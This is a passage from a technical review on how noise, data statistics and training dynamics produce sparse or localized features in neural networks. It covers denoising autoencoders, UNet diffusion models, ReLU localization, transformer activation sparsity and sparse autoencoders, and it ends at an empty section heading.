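For the Gaussian source, the best denoiser multiplies every observation by 0.47, so it has no threshold. For the sparse source, the best denoiser shrinks small observations almost to zero and keeps most of the value of large ones. The switch happens around y = 2.7, where x is as likely to be zero as not. Its average squared error on the sparse source is about 0.21, compared with 0.47 for the linear denoiser.

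The estimate at y = 1 is small but not zero, because the mean of x, rather than its most probable value, minimises squared error. A ReLU unit with a negative bias can approximate the flat part of the curve by outputting exactly zero there. So the exact zeros in a trained network come from the shape of ReLU, while the data and the noise determine where the threshold should be.

A threshold helps only if the unit measures x with little mixing from other sources. The sparse source has a kurtosis of 30, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. An equal mixture of 100 independent sources like it has a kurtosis of only 3.27, and the best estimate of the mixture from its own noisy value is close to linear. Noise therefore favours sparse codes only where the data have sparse directions, and a network denoises better if it finds them. *Denoising Is Stein* (2026) similarly argues that if a diffusion model's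 data have a hidden non-Gaussian direction, the network can beat the best denoiser for Gaussian data only by detecting that direction.

Finding sparse structure can take a lot of data. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) found that standard diffusion models trained on natural images learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones. They proved that, in a simplified model, the number of examples needed to learn pairwise statistics grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. For the fourth-order statistics that kurtosis measures, it grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of dimensions, unless the pairwise and fourth-order structures are related. A denoiser might therefore behave almost linearly for a long time before it learns any sparse directions. This could partly explain why Bricken and colleagues' edge detectors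 took thousands of epochs to form.

### Coring

Engineers removed noise from images by thresholding long before anyone trained networks to do it. Their technique, coring, splits an image into bands of coarse and fine detail and suppresses small values in the finer bands. Most consumer video recorders used a simple version. *Noise Removal via Bayesian Wavelet Coring* (Simoncelli and Adelson, 1996) replaced the hand-picked thresholds with the kind of calculation shown above.

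They split each image into bands at four scales and four orientations. Most values in a band are near zero because photographs are mostly smooth, while occasional edges produce large values. In one band of their test photograph, the kurtosis was 9.8, compared with 2.9 in the same band of a white-noise image. They fitted each band with a density proportional to exp(−|x/s|^p). The fitted p was usually between 0.5 and 1, where 1 gives the Laplace distribution behind the L1 penalty and lower values give a sharper peak and heavier tails. They then computed the best estimate for every possible observation and rebuilt the image.

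The resulting curve looked like the soft thresholds engineers were already using. When the noisy picture had a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.0 decibels, coring raised it to 13.8, while a Wiener filter, which rescales each band linearly, raised it to 11.9. Coring left about a third less squared error than the Wiener filter at all three noise levels tested. The test used only one photograph, but it shows that sparse directions in real images help a denoiser a good deal. The bands were designed by hand, whereas a network has to learn its own filters.

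### Denoising and the data distribution

For Gaussian noise, the best denoiser always has the same form, known as Tweedie's formula:

$$f^*(y)=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)$$

Here p_σ is the density of the noisy data, and the gradient of its logarithm, called the score, points towards more probable inputs. In the example above, the slope of log p_σ is −0.95 at y = 1 and −0.47 at y = 4. Adding these to y gives 0.05 and 3.53, the same estimates as before. The slope is steeper near the density's sharp peak at zero, so observations there are moved further towards zero than larger ones.

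According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), the formula is named after a personal communication by Maurice Tweedie, and Miyasawa published it independently in 1961. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) stresses that the formula uses the density of the noisy data, not the clean data, and that it gives the best estimate in a single step at any noise level. A network that denoises perfectly at every noise level has therefore learned the distribution of the data, which is why repeated denoising can generate new images.

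Tweedie's formula determines the best output but leaves the hidden units open. A second identity gives a better idea of what the loss asks of them. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, use it to explain why denoisers suppress most directions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-f(y)\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\|y-f(y)\|^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,J(y)\big]-n\sigma^2$$

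J is the network's Jacobian at the noisy picture, tr J is the sum of J's diagonal entries, and n is the number of inputs. Up to a constant, the denoising loss is thus the error in rebuilding the noisy picture plus a penalty on tr J.

In a ReLU autoencoder, tr J is the sum of w_j · d_j over the active units. If that product is 1 for every unit, the penalty is 2σ² per active unit.

This is similar to the count of active units that a sparsity penalty should ideally measure, but like the Jacobian penalty, it doesn't change when two identical units, each with half the atom, replace a single unit. The loss limits how many directions of the input reach the output, but a network can use any number of units to carry each direction. So a good denoiser of photographs has to limit which directions it passes, but its activations don't have to be sparse.

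### A different basis for every picture

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for this selectivity in trained networks. Most of their experiments used a UNet, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture in encoder blocks, processes it in a middle block and enlarges it in decoder blocks. Skip connections carry detail directly from the encoder to the decoder.

When a denoising network has no biases, its output for a noisy picture y is exactly J(y)y, where J(y) is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the input. The network shrinks the picture along each eigenvector of J(y) by a factor equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. For a network trained on 100,000 faces, these factors fell off rapidly from largest to smallest. The clean face was sparse in this basis, with large coefficients along the few directions that the network kept and small ones elsewhere.

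A sparse basis makes denoising easier. If a denoiser were given the size c of each clean coefficient, it could apply the usual shrinkage formula with c² as the variance, leaving an expected squared error of c²σ²/(c² + σ²) per coefficient, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1, the total error is 0.99 for an image with a single nonzero coefficient of 10, and 50 for an image with the same energy spread over 100 coefficients of 1.

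But the basis is different for every picture. Its directions are waves that run along the contours of the particular face or fill its smooth areas, so they don't form a fixed dictionary or correspond to individual units. Removing the biases also rules out the fixed thresholds that Bricken and colleagues' networks learned. Without biases, doubling the contrast of the noisy picture doubles the output, so any effective threshold has to scale with the contrast.

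Some of the structure comes from the architecture. Pictures of a single disk that varies only in position, size and two brightness levels have five degrees of freedom, so at low noise the best denoiser keeps about five directions. The UNet kept those plus some extra waves along the disk's edge and across the background, and it kept more of these waves as the noise fell. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, the network denoised much less well. A fully connected network would have denoised the shuffled faces as well as the originals, since its architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. By the strictest meaning of "without supervision" in the first section, the features of a convolutional denoiser therefore don't count as learned from data alone.

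### Specialized channels in the middle of a UNet

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) examined the hidden layers of a UNet with about 13 million parameters. They trained it to remove noise from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The amount of noise varied randomly from photograph to photograph, and the network received neither the noise level nor any labels.

A channel in a convolutional network is one unit repeated at every position in the picture. The researchers averaged each channel over all positions, which gives one number per channel and 512 numbers for the middle block. They measured how sparse such a list is with the participation ratio, a soft count of its active entries. Two versions are in common use:

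$$\frac{\big(\sum_i|\phi_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i\phi_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\big(\sum_i\phi_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i\phi_i^4}$$

The second version is the reciprocal of the inverse participation ratio that Ingrosso and Goldt applied to weights. If k entries are equal and the rest are zero, both versions give k. For the list (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the first gives 1.6 and the second gives 1.1, so small nonzero values hardly count.

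The averages became sparser in the middle and decoder blocks. In the middle block, each picture used roughly 100 to 150 of the 512 channels, or 20% to 30%. That is much less sparse than Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, where a picture could activate about 6% of the units or fewer. Every channel is active on some pictures, and different pictures use different channels, so dead units don't explain the sparsity.

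The channels in the middle block fall into two groups, specialized and common. Specialized channels are sparse: each responds to few pictures, and the pictures that activate it most share a visible property. One channel responds to people, another to repeating textures and a third to pictures with left-right symmetry. Common channels are dense. They respond to most pictures, usually more strongly than specialized channels do, and to a wider range of frequencies and orientations. The researchers suggest that common channels represent shared properties such as brightness or the overall layout of a scene.

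The specialized channels are good candidates for learned features, and they represent more abstract things than edges. But the evidence for what they represent is visual and comes mostly from the images that activate them most strongly. A channel may also respond moderately to other things.

Averaging over positions also hides the number of units active at each position, which is the closest equivalent of activation sparsity in a fully connected layer. By the middle block, three rounds of downsampling have reduced the image to an 8 × 8 grid. A channel with an activation of 6.4 at one of the 64 positions and zero at the others has the same average as a channel with an activation of 0.1 everywhere.

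### What the channel averages contain

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli tested what information the 512 averages preserve by using them to guide the generation of new pictures. They recorded the averages for a target photograph and started from random noise. At each step they adjusted the noisy picture until its averages matched the target's, then used the same network to remove some of the noise.

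The results closely resembled the target. Large structures appeared in the right places, while the details and their positions varied. The correct placement of large structures is surprising because averaging discards the position of each activation. Some channels must respond differently depending on where a structure is, and the zeros that the network adds around the image's border may help cause this.

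The averages were similar at different noise levels, especially in the common channels, but they fell sharply towards zero at very low noise. A nearly clean picture needs little correction, and the skip connections can carry it past the middle block. The channels therefore seem to represent what the network needs to separate the picture from the noise, rather than a general description of the picture.

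Pictures with similar averages also look alike to people. When the researchers sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters by their averages, the clusters were well separated, with centres more than two standard deviations apart, while ImageNet's own classes overlapped much more. The clusters matched object classes only partly. Dogs were grouped by pose rather than breed, and one cluster contained both dogs and athletes, all on grass. Denoising alone can thus produce meaningful similarities between images without labels, though these are often in layout and texture.

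These results don't establish that noise causes the sparsity. The study had no comparison network trained without noise. Training the same UNet to reproduce clean images wouldn't be very informative, because it could copy them through its skip connections. ReLU networks can also develop many zeros without learning features, as GPT-nano did. A better test would be to train the same UNet to denoise Gaussian images with the same pairwise correlations as photographs. If its middle block were equally sparse, the sparsity would have little to do with the features of photographs. The results also come from one family of convolutional networks, while many diffusion models now use transformers.

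### Useful features and sparse features

Earlier work had shown that diffusion models learn useful features. In *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (2023), Xiang, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of a diffusion model that had been trained without labels. The classifier reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It worked best with activations from partway through the decoder and a small amount of noise on the input.

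Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, asked which parts of a diffusion model are responsible for the features it learns. They started with a transformer and simplified it step by step until it resembled a classical denoising autoencoder. A single noise level was enough for decent features. The most important factor was adding the noise to a compressed version of the picture, with 16 or 32 numbers for each patch instead of 768. Denoising uncompressed pixels gave much worse features. PCA worked well for the compression.

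Neither study measured sparsity, and a linear classifier works just as well if the information is spread over many units. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on diffusion models, as in *SharedSAE* (2026). This would be less necessary if each unit already had a clear meaning.

### Sparse coding trained as a denoiser

In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) started with a sparse coding model and turned it into a denoiser. The model infers non-negative activations from a noisy image under an L1 penalty and outputs the reconstruction. Its units can also excite or suppress each other through a matrix of connections. Training adjusts the atoms, the connections and the strength of each unit's penalty to minimise the denoising error alone.

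On greyscale natural scenes, the atoms became Gabor-like, and units with aligned orientations learned to excite each other. The model denoised about as well as a UNet with the same number of parameters. Without the learned connections, it filled noisy areas with spurious edges. Training gave the penalty and the connections more weight as the noise increased, much as λ = σ²/b suggests.

A sparse coding model can learn both its dictionary and how strongly to enforce sparsity from a denoising loss. This doesn't show that the UNet does anything similar internally, since two networks can produce nearly the same output in different ways. It also doesn't show that noise produces sparse features without a sparsity penalty, because Yun and colleagues built the L1 term into the model.

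After training on faces, more than 30% of the model's units had atoms close to zero. These units would look dead judging by their receptive fields, and they contribute nothing visible to the reconstruction. But removing their influence made denoising much worse at high noise, apparently because they coordinate distant parts of the face.

### When sparse units store training pictures

A denoiser can also be very sparse because it has memorised its data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a ReLU denoising autoencoder much like Bricken and colleagues', but without biases and with a small penalty on squared weights. They proved that if there are at least as many hidden units as training pictures, and the pictures, as vectors, all point in sufficiently different directions, the loss has a local minimum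 where each active unit stores one training picture and the other units have zero weights.

When such a network receives a noisy copy of a training picture, a single unit responds strongly. With a negligible weight penalty, the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\|x\|^2}{\sigma^2+\|x\|^2},$$

which is always less than σ², however many pixels the picture has. The copying network's error on CIFAR-10 is more than 3,072 times as large. By the usual measures, this code is almost perfectly sparse, and it denoises the training set extremely well, but its units represent individual photographs rather than features that photographs share.

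In experiments with faces, a network trained on five pictures stored them in its weights. Another, trained on 10,000 pictures, learned patterns common to many faces, and its activity was spread over more units. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in large diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, where memorised pictures produced activity concentrated in a few units, and they could use this concentration to detect such pictures. The sparsest responses in these models are therefore often the least likely to represent general features.

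Bricken and colleagues' main network had 10,000 units for 50,000 pictures, too few for each picture to have its own unit, though their largest layer had enough, with 100,000.

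## Can localized or sparse features arise with neither a sparsity penalty nor added noise?

The best denoiser for Gaussian data is linear and has no threshold, so noise can favour sparse features only if the data have some non-Gaussian structure. That structure and a nonlinear unit may be enough to produce such features without noise. Artificial images allow the cleanest tests of this idea, because an experimenter can change their higher-order statistics while keeping the correlations between pairs of pixels fixed.

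### Short-range and long-range correlations

Ingrosso and Goldt began with 28 × 28 images of smoothed Gaussian noise, in which nearby pixels have similar values. They then passed each pixel z_i through an S-shaped function ψ:

$$x_i = \frac{\psi(g z_i)}{Z(g)}$$

Z(g) keeps each pixel's variance at 1, and the gain g controls the sharpness of the image. At low gain, ψ is nearly a straight line and the image stays Gaussian. At high gain, most pixels are near one of two extreme values, so the image consists of light and dark patches with sharp edges.

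The images came in two classes, with correlation lengths of 10% and 20% of the image's width. A network with 100 hidden units learned to tell the classes apart with more than 98% accuracy. It received a new image at every step, so it couldn't succeed by memorising. About half of the units became localized and detected the long-range class. The others detected the short-range class with rapid waves that covered the whole image.

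Next, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced each class with Gaussian images that had the same covariance. The network was only slightly less accurate, but all its units learned waves rather than localized features. The images in both experiments had the same pairwise correlations, so the higher-order statistics must have caused the localization.

The effect was absent early in training, when the networks had the same error on both kinds of image. A theory that treats pre-activations as Gaussian predicted this error correctly until the weights began to localize. Like the diffusion models in the previous section, these networks learned pairwise statistics first.

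In a simplified model with one unit, Ingrosso and Goldt split the weight update into a part that depends on pairwise correlations and a part that depends on the fourth-order cumulant, which measures dependence among groups of four pixels that pairwise correlations don't explain. When they dropped the second part, the weights didn't localize at any gain.

### How one ReLU unit becomes localized

Lufkin and colleagues worked out which higher-order statistics matter by analysing a single ReLU unit with no bias, whose output max(w · x, 0) should be 1 for long-range images and 0 for short-range ones. They assumed that pixels far apart are nearly independent, that shifting an image sideways with wrap-around doesn't change its probability, and that an image and its negative are equally likely.

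They also assumed that one pixel's value shifts the average of the other pixels in proportion, without changing their covariance. This holds for Gaussian pixels and for pixels that are always +1 or −1. Early in training, if there are many pixels, the weights then approximately follow

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,$$

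where τ is the learning rate, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the pixel covariances of the short-range and long-range classes. The function φ, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, acts on each entry separately.

If pixels have a variance of 1, entry i inside the brackets is the correlation, a, between pixel i and the unit's pre-activation on long-range images. Then φ(a) is the average value of pixel i over the long-range images that activate the unit. A pixel that tends to be bright when the unit is active therefore gains weight. The second term is linear in the weights and stops them from growing without limit.

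The amplifier depends on the distribution of a single pixel X in the long-range class:

$$\varphi(a)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[X\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{aX}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\right)\right]$$

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The table gives φ for three distributions with variance 1. In the last column, the pixel is zero 90% of the time and otherwise ±3.16.

| Correlation a | Gaussian pixel | Pixel at ±1 | Mostly zero pixel |
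|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

For Gaussian pixels, φ is a straight line, so the update is linear apart from a shared scale factor. Because shifting the images doesn't change their statistics, each wave component of the weights grows or shrinks at its own rate, and the weights end up as a wave.

For pixels at ±1, φ bends upwards. If the random starting weights are slightly larger in one neighbourhood, the correlations are higher there, so those weights grow more than proportionally. The difference widens and produces a localized bump. For mostly zero pixels, φ flattens out and the neighbourhood with larger weights loses its advantage. The average of a pixel can't exceed its average absolute value, which is 1 for the ±1 pixel and 0.32 for the mostly zero one.

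Expanding φ for small a shows that kurtosis decides which way it bends:

$$\varphi(a)\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left(a+\frac{3-\kappa}{6}\,a^3\right)$$

The kurtosis κ is 3 for a Gaussian. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that a unit becomes localized if the pixels' excess kurtosis, κ − 3, is sufficiently negative, and doesn't if it is sufficiently positive. (One sentence in their appendix has the sign the wrong way round, but the formula and the experiments agree with the main text.)

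The test used two families of images with adjustable kurtosis and 30 random starting points. The inverse participation ratio was close to its maximum of 1 when the excess kurtosis was negative and close to zero when it was positive. On images made only of ±1 pixels, the equation also correctly predicted the position of the bump's peak in 26 of 28 runs, although it is strictly valid only until the weights start to localize.

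Networks with ten hidden units mostly followed the same rule. But when the output weights could also change, some units learned slow waves even at negative excess kurtosis.

### Heavy tails that don't localize anything

Sparse coding and independent component analysis exploit positive excess kurtosis in photographs, yet here it prevents localization. This is partly because the learning rules differ. Independent component analysis searches for any departure from a Gaussian, and Lufkin and colleagues found that it learned localized filters from pixels with an excess kurtosis of 7.66. It also matters whether one measures the kurtosis of the pixels or of a unit's pre-activation.

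Elliptical distributions illustrate the second point. Each image drawn from one is a random direction stretched by a fixed matrix, with every pixel multiplied by the same random size. This family includes Gaussian distributions and some with extremely heavy tails. Lufkin and colleagues proved that on elliptical data with the last two of their symmetries, a single ReLU unit's weights settle into a wave. The proof needs a condition on the two covariance matrices that seems to hold in practice.

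The most extreme test used a distribution that gives the pre-activation infinite kurtosis, and the unit still learned a wave. Across three elliptical distributions, the best-fitting wave differed from the learned weights by 4% to 10% of the weight vector's length.

For any elliptical distribution, the average image among those that activate the unit is proportional to Σw, just as for Gaussian data. The random scale changes the contrast of the whole image without singling out any location. A unit can therefore have high lifetime sparseness, measured by kurtosis, without having learned a feature, simply because a few images have high contrast and activate it much more strongly than the rest.

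### Localized weights with dense activity

These experiments remove the sparsity penalty and the noise, but they rely heavily on class labels. In the equation above, the amplifier term comes entirely from the images with label 1.

The units also aren't sparse. Since an image and its negative are equally likely, a ReLU unit with no bias is active on exactly half of the images, whether or not its weights are localized. In Ingrosso and Goldt's networks, the excess kurtosis of the pre-activations started near zero and became negative as the weights localized. It would be positive if the pre-activations were usually near zero and occasionally very large, as in a sparse unit.

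It is also unclear how far the results apply to photographs. The outputs of Bell and Sejnowski's whitening filters, which are essentially whitened pixels, had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Lufkin and colleagues' rule predicts no localization for such pixels. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks trained to classify real images don't develop localized receptive fields without help such as pruning or special regularization.

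The learned bumps also lack the stripes of a Gabor filter. Lufkin and colleagues suggest that noise might explain orientation, citing Karklin and Simoncelli, but oriented filters appeared in Karklin and Simoncelli's model when the noise was low.

### Learning from waves before the eyes open

Many newborn animals have a working visual cortex before they have seen anything, which is hard to explain with any theory that relies on photographs. But waves of spontaneous activity spread across the developing retina, and later stages of the visual system produce patterned activity of their own. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, proposed that the visual system learns from this activity in the same way that it later learns from natural scenes.

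Albert and colleagues simulated the waves with a simple rule on a square grid. A randomly chosen fraction p of the points is available to become active. A wave starts at a random place and activates every available point within a radius of 3. Any other available point becomes active once at least t points within a radius of 3 of it are active, and the wave stops when no more points can be activated. Waves die out quickly when p is low and spread across the grid when it is high. They mostly used values at the boundary between these two behaviors, where the patterns look similar at every scale.

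Independent component analysis of 10,000 patches from these patterns gave localized, oriented filters like those from natural images. A more realistic simulation of retinal waves gave similar filters. White noise produced no recognisable structure. Noise with roughly the same pairwise correlations as photographs also produced none, because it has no edges.

The random activity here is the data itself, unlike the noise in a denoising autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues added noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, and their network had to remove it. The waves have structure, and the model has to represent them. The experiment therefore supports the view that data statistics shape receptive fields, but it doesn't test whether added noise does.

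The result also doesn't show that data statistics are enough, since independent component analysis is designed to favor heavy-tailed outputs. Real retinal waves aren't at the boundary that Albert and colleagues chose, and in many species they stay fairly small. The result is best read as proof that activity generated inside an animal could train edge detectors.

### Zeros in ordinary transformers

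In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that activity was very sparse in ordinary transformers with ReLU units. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 units in each feedforward layer, about half of the units were active at the start of training. By the end, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 units per layer. In a transformer that classified images, the average was 6.3%.

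In the first layer of T5, every unit responded to some of the 409,600 tokens tested, so dead units don't explain the sparsity. Of these units, 93.5% were active on less than a tenth of the tokens. Deeper and wider models had a smaller share of active units, although the wider ones had more in total.

T5 is an imperfect example of training without noise because it learns to restore missing stretches of text, much as the first denoising autoencoders restored missing pixels. The image classifier had no such task but was nearly as sparse.

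Li and colleagues removed possible causes of sparsity from the image classifier's training one at a time. Fewer than 10% of units were active in every layer when the labels were completely random, and also when random pixels replaced the photographs. When every training image and label was random and new, so that there was nothing to memorise, the share of active units rose to between 10% and 20% in some middle layers, still far below the starting level. Sparse activity in these networks therefore doesn't require any features in the data.

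They traced the sparsity to the first steps of training. Let h be the activations of the last hidden layer, v_j the output weights of unit j and y the target. For the squared error, the gradient with respect to an active unit i is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\,\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_j h_j v_j-y\Big\|^2=\|v_i\|^2h_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(v_i\cdot v_j)\,h_j-v_i\cdot y.$$

At initialization the output weights are random, so the last two terms average to zero, leaving only the first, which is positive. Each active unit mostly adds random error to the output, and gradient descent reduces that error by making the unit less active. A unit that is already inactive on an input has a gradient of zero there, so training on that input doesn't reactivate it.

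Shvetsov and colleagues extended the proof from the last hidden layer to every layer. In most of the networks they trained, between 60% and 80% of pre-activations ended up negative. The main exception, at 44%, was an image classifier with batch normalization, which subtracts the mean and so counteracts the drift toward negative values. Both proofs apply only at initialization, so they explain why activity falls at first but not the level at which it settles.

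### Noise from the training algorithm

Ordinary training with SGD is noisy even when nobody adds noise, because each update uses a gradient estimated from a few examples instead of the whole dataset. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that this gradient noise makes networks sparse.

With a squared error and one example per update, SGD is equivalent to using the whole dataset for each update with random noise added to the labels. The variance of that noise is proportional to the training loss. If the learning rate is small, the loss soon falls and the noise fades. If the learning rate is large, the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, so the loss stays high and the noise persists until someone lowers the learning rate.

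Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise reduces how strongly the network's output depends on its weights, wherever fitting the data doesn't require that dependence. In a single layer of ReLU units, the output depends on a unit's incoming weights only for inputs that activate the unit, so the noise would leave each unit active on as few training examples as possible. The supporting theory covers only a much simpler linear model, where using the whole dataset at each step with a large learning rate generally didn't find the sparsest solution, so the randomness mattered as well as the step size.

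Their largest experiments used DenseNet, a deep convolutional image classifier, with no penalty on weights or activity. Near the output, the feature sparsity coefficient was typically 10% to 20% with large learning rates and 50% to 60% with small ones. The networks trained with large learning rates also made fewer errors on new images.

This coefficient counts a group of units as one if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95, so it isn't the same as the share of active units. If all 100 units in a layer were active but formed ten groups of near-duplicates, the coefficient would be 10%. Dead units would lower it too. The DenseNet result therefore shows that large learning rates give simpler representations, but not how much of the change comes from selective units.

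Peng and colleagues object that explanations like these depend on very shallow networks, a single training step or noise added by hand. They propose one for deep networks, based on how sharply the loss changes when the weights change. If a unit is active, the slope of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is g·x, where x is the layer's input and g is the slope with respect to the unit's activation. If the unit is inactive, the slope is zero. Squaring and adding up these slopes gives, roughly,

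$$\text{number of active units}\approx\frac{\text{sum of squared slopes}}{\|x\|^2\,\overline{g^2}},$$

where the bar denotes an average over active units. SGD tends to favour flat regions of the loss, which keeps the numerator low.

This identity can't show causation, so the argument depends on measurements. When Peng and colleagues tracked the quantities during training, activity fell because the denominator grew faster than the numerator, which can happen without the loss becoming flatter. They provide better evidence by changing the network to lower the numerator or raise the denominator. Together with a new activation function, these changes improved sparsity by at least 36% relative to ordinary transformers.

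### Near-zeros in recent language models

Most recent language models use smooth activation functions, such as SiLU and GELU, that almost never output exactly zero, though many of their activations are very small. Shvetsov and colleagues switched image classifiers trained with GELU to ReLU and trained them for one more pass through the data. Between 58% and 74% of activations became zero, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

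*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* reports a different test on the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The test sets the smallest activations in the feedforward layers to zero and finds the largest share that can be zeroed without lowering a model's performance by more than 1%. This share was generally higher in larger models.

LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that generates text by filling in masked words, tolerated 68% on average. On three shared tasks, it tolerated slightly more than a Llama model with the same architecture. This would be expected if training on corrupted text encouraged sparsity, but the models differed in more than their training task.

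These tests measure how much of a layer a model can do without, not how selective the layer's units are. The inputs to the feedforward layers tolerated about as many zeros as the gate activations, although only the gates come directly from an activation function. This tolerance may simply reflect redundancy.

### Why did the noise-free autoencoders stay dense?

Ordinary training does not always make networks sparse. Without added noise, Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder became fully dense on the embeddings, although their small GPT-2 models became fairly sparse.

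The push at the first training step can't explain this difference. Li and colleagues' theorem holds for any target that doesn't depend on the output weights, including the target of an autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights. The autoencoder therefore starts with the same push towards lower activity, and later training reverses it.

The position of the autoencoder's only hidden layer may matter, since it is the network's first layer. Shvetsov and colleagues found that a first layer's weights don't drift, because its inputs haven't passed through an activation function.

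Gradient noise is another possible explanation. An overcomplete autoencoder can reconstruct clean inputs almost perfectly, so its loss approaches zero and the gradient noise fades. A language model's loss can't reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. Adding noise to an autoencoder's inputs also keeps its loss above zero, so it may make the network sparse partly by sustaining the gradient noise. This would fit the results on embeddings, where large batches prevented sparsity. But gradient noise can't be the whole explanation, because full-batch training on noisy pixels still produced a sparse network.

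Input noise makes the gradients noisy and adds extra terms to the averaged loss. Adding the noise to the autoencoder's targets instead would separate these two effects, because the gradients would stay noisy throughout training but the averaged loss would change only by a constant. If the network became sparse, gradient noise alone would be enough to cause sparsity. If it stayed dense, input noise would have to work mainly through the extra loss terms.

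## What do these results imply for sparse autoencoders?

An overcomplete autoencoder trained without noise can learn a dense code that people can't interpret. Researchers prevent this in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by imposing sparsity, as Olshausen and Field did, but they train SAEs on the activations of another neural network instead of photographs. They want to know which features that network uses, so it matters whether an SAE's features come from the network or from the SAE's own training.

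### From image patches to language models

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a transformer's residual stream, a list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token and that each layer reads and adds to. They run the model on a large amount of text, record the list after one of the layers, and train the SAE to rebuild it. The original SAE is the ReLU autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues with an L1 penalty in place of the noise. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of a fairly typical size on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose list has 2,304 numbers. Each SAE had 73,728 atoms, 32 for every number in the list, and learned from 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU.

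Sparse autoencoders inherit the overcomplete dictionary, the sparsity penalty and the need to control atom length from sparse coding. The biggest change is the one-step encoder, which can miss features. It replaces the separate optimisation problem that Olshausen and Field solved for each input, which would take far too long for 500 million tokens.

Many designers have also replaced the L1 penalty, which shrinks the activations it keeps, with TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU. Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the input without the rest, which encourages general features to come first.

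Two publications brought the method to language models in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) appeared in September. In October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported many interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Its first author, Trenton Bricken, was also the first author of the paper on noise. Researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

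### Interference as a kind of noise

The case for SAEs rests on superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a small network that compresses a list of features s into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$x=Ws,\qquad \hat{s}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x+b)$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

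The pentagon shows why a negative bias helps. Neighbouring atoms are 72 degrees apart, so the overlap between two of length 1 is 0.31. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the outputs for features 2 and 5 each receive 0.31, although neither feature is there. Elhage and colleagues call this interference and compare it to noise. A bias of −0.31 removes the interference and leaves 0.69 for feature 1, just as a denoising autoencoder's thresholds block random noise.

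Interference resembles noise more closely in higher dimensions. Suppose 20 features with random directions are active in 768 dimensions, each with a value of 1. The interference reaching an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(20/768), or 0.16, the same as Gaussian input noise with σ = 0.16 would cause. A threshold of 0.5 would block it about 999 times in 1,000, but a dictionary of 4,096 atoms would still have about four false activations per input, alongside the 20 real ones.

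But interference, unlike random noise, is determined by which features are present and their values. Suppose features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both present with a value of 1. Their atoms add up to 0.62 times atom 2, which lies between them, so the network outputs 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for the two features that are actually present. No threshold can correct this, because feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62 would produce exactly the same x. Features 1 and 3 cause the same error whenever they occur together, so a learner can't average it out over many examples, as it could with the varying errors from Gaussian noise.

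An SAE also has no noise to remove from its input, because it has to reconstruct the whole sum of atoms. Interference appears only when the encoder projects that sum onto individual atoms, and an encoder with more steps could subtract much of it. The work on noise therefore helps justify an SAE's thresholds, but it doesn't show that the atoms are correct.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

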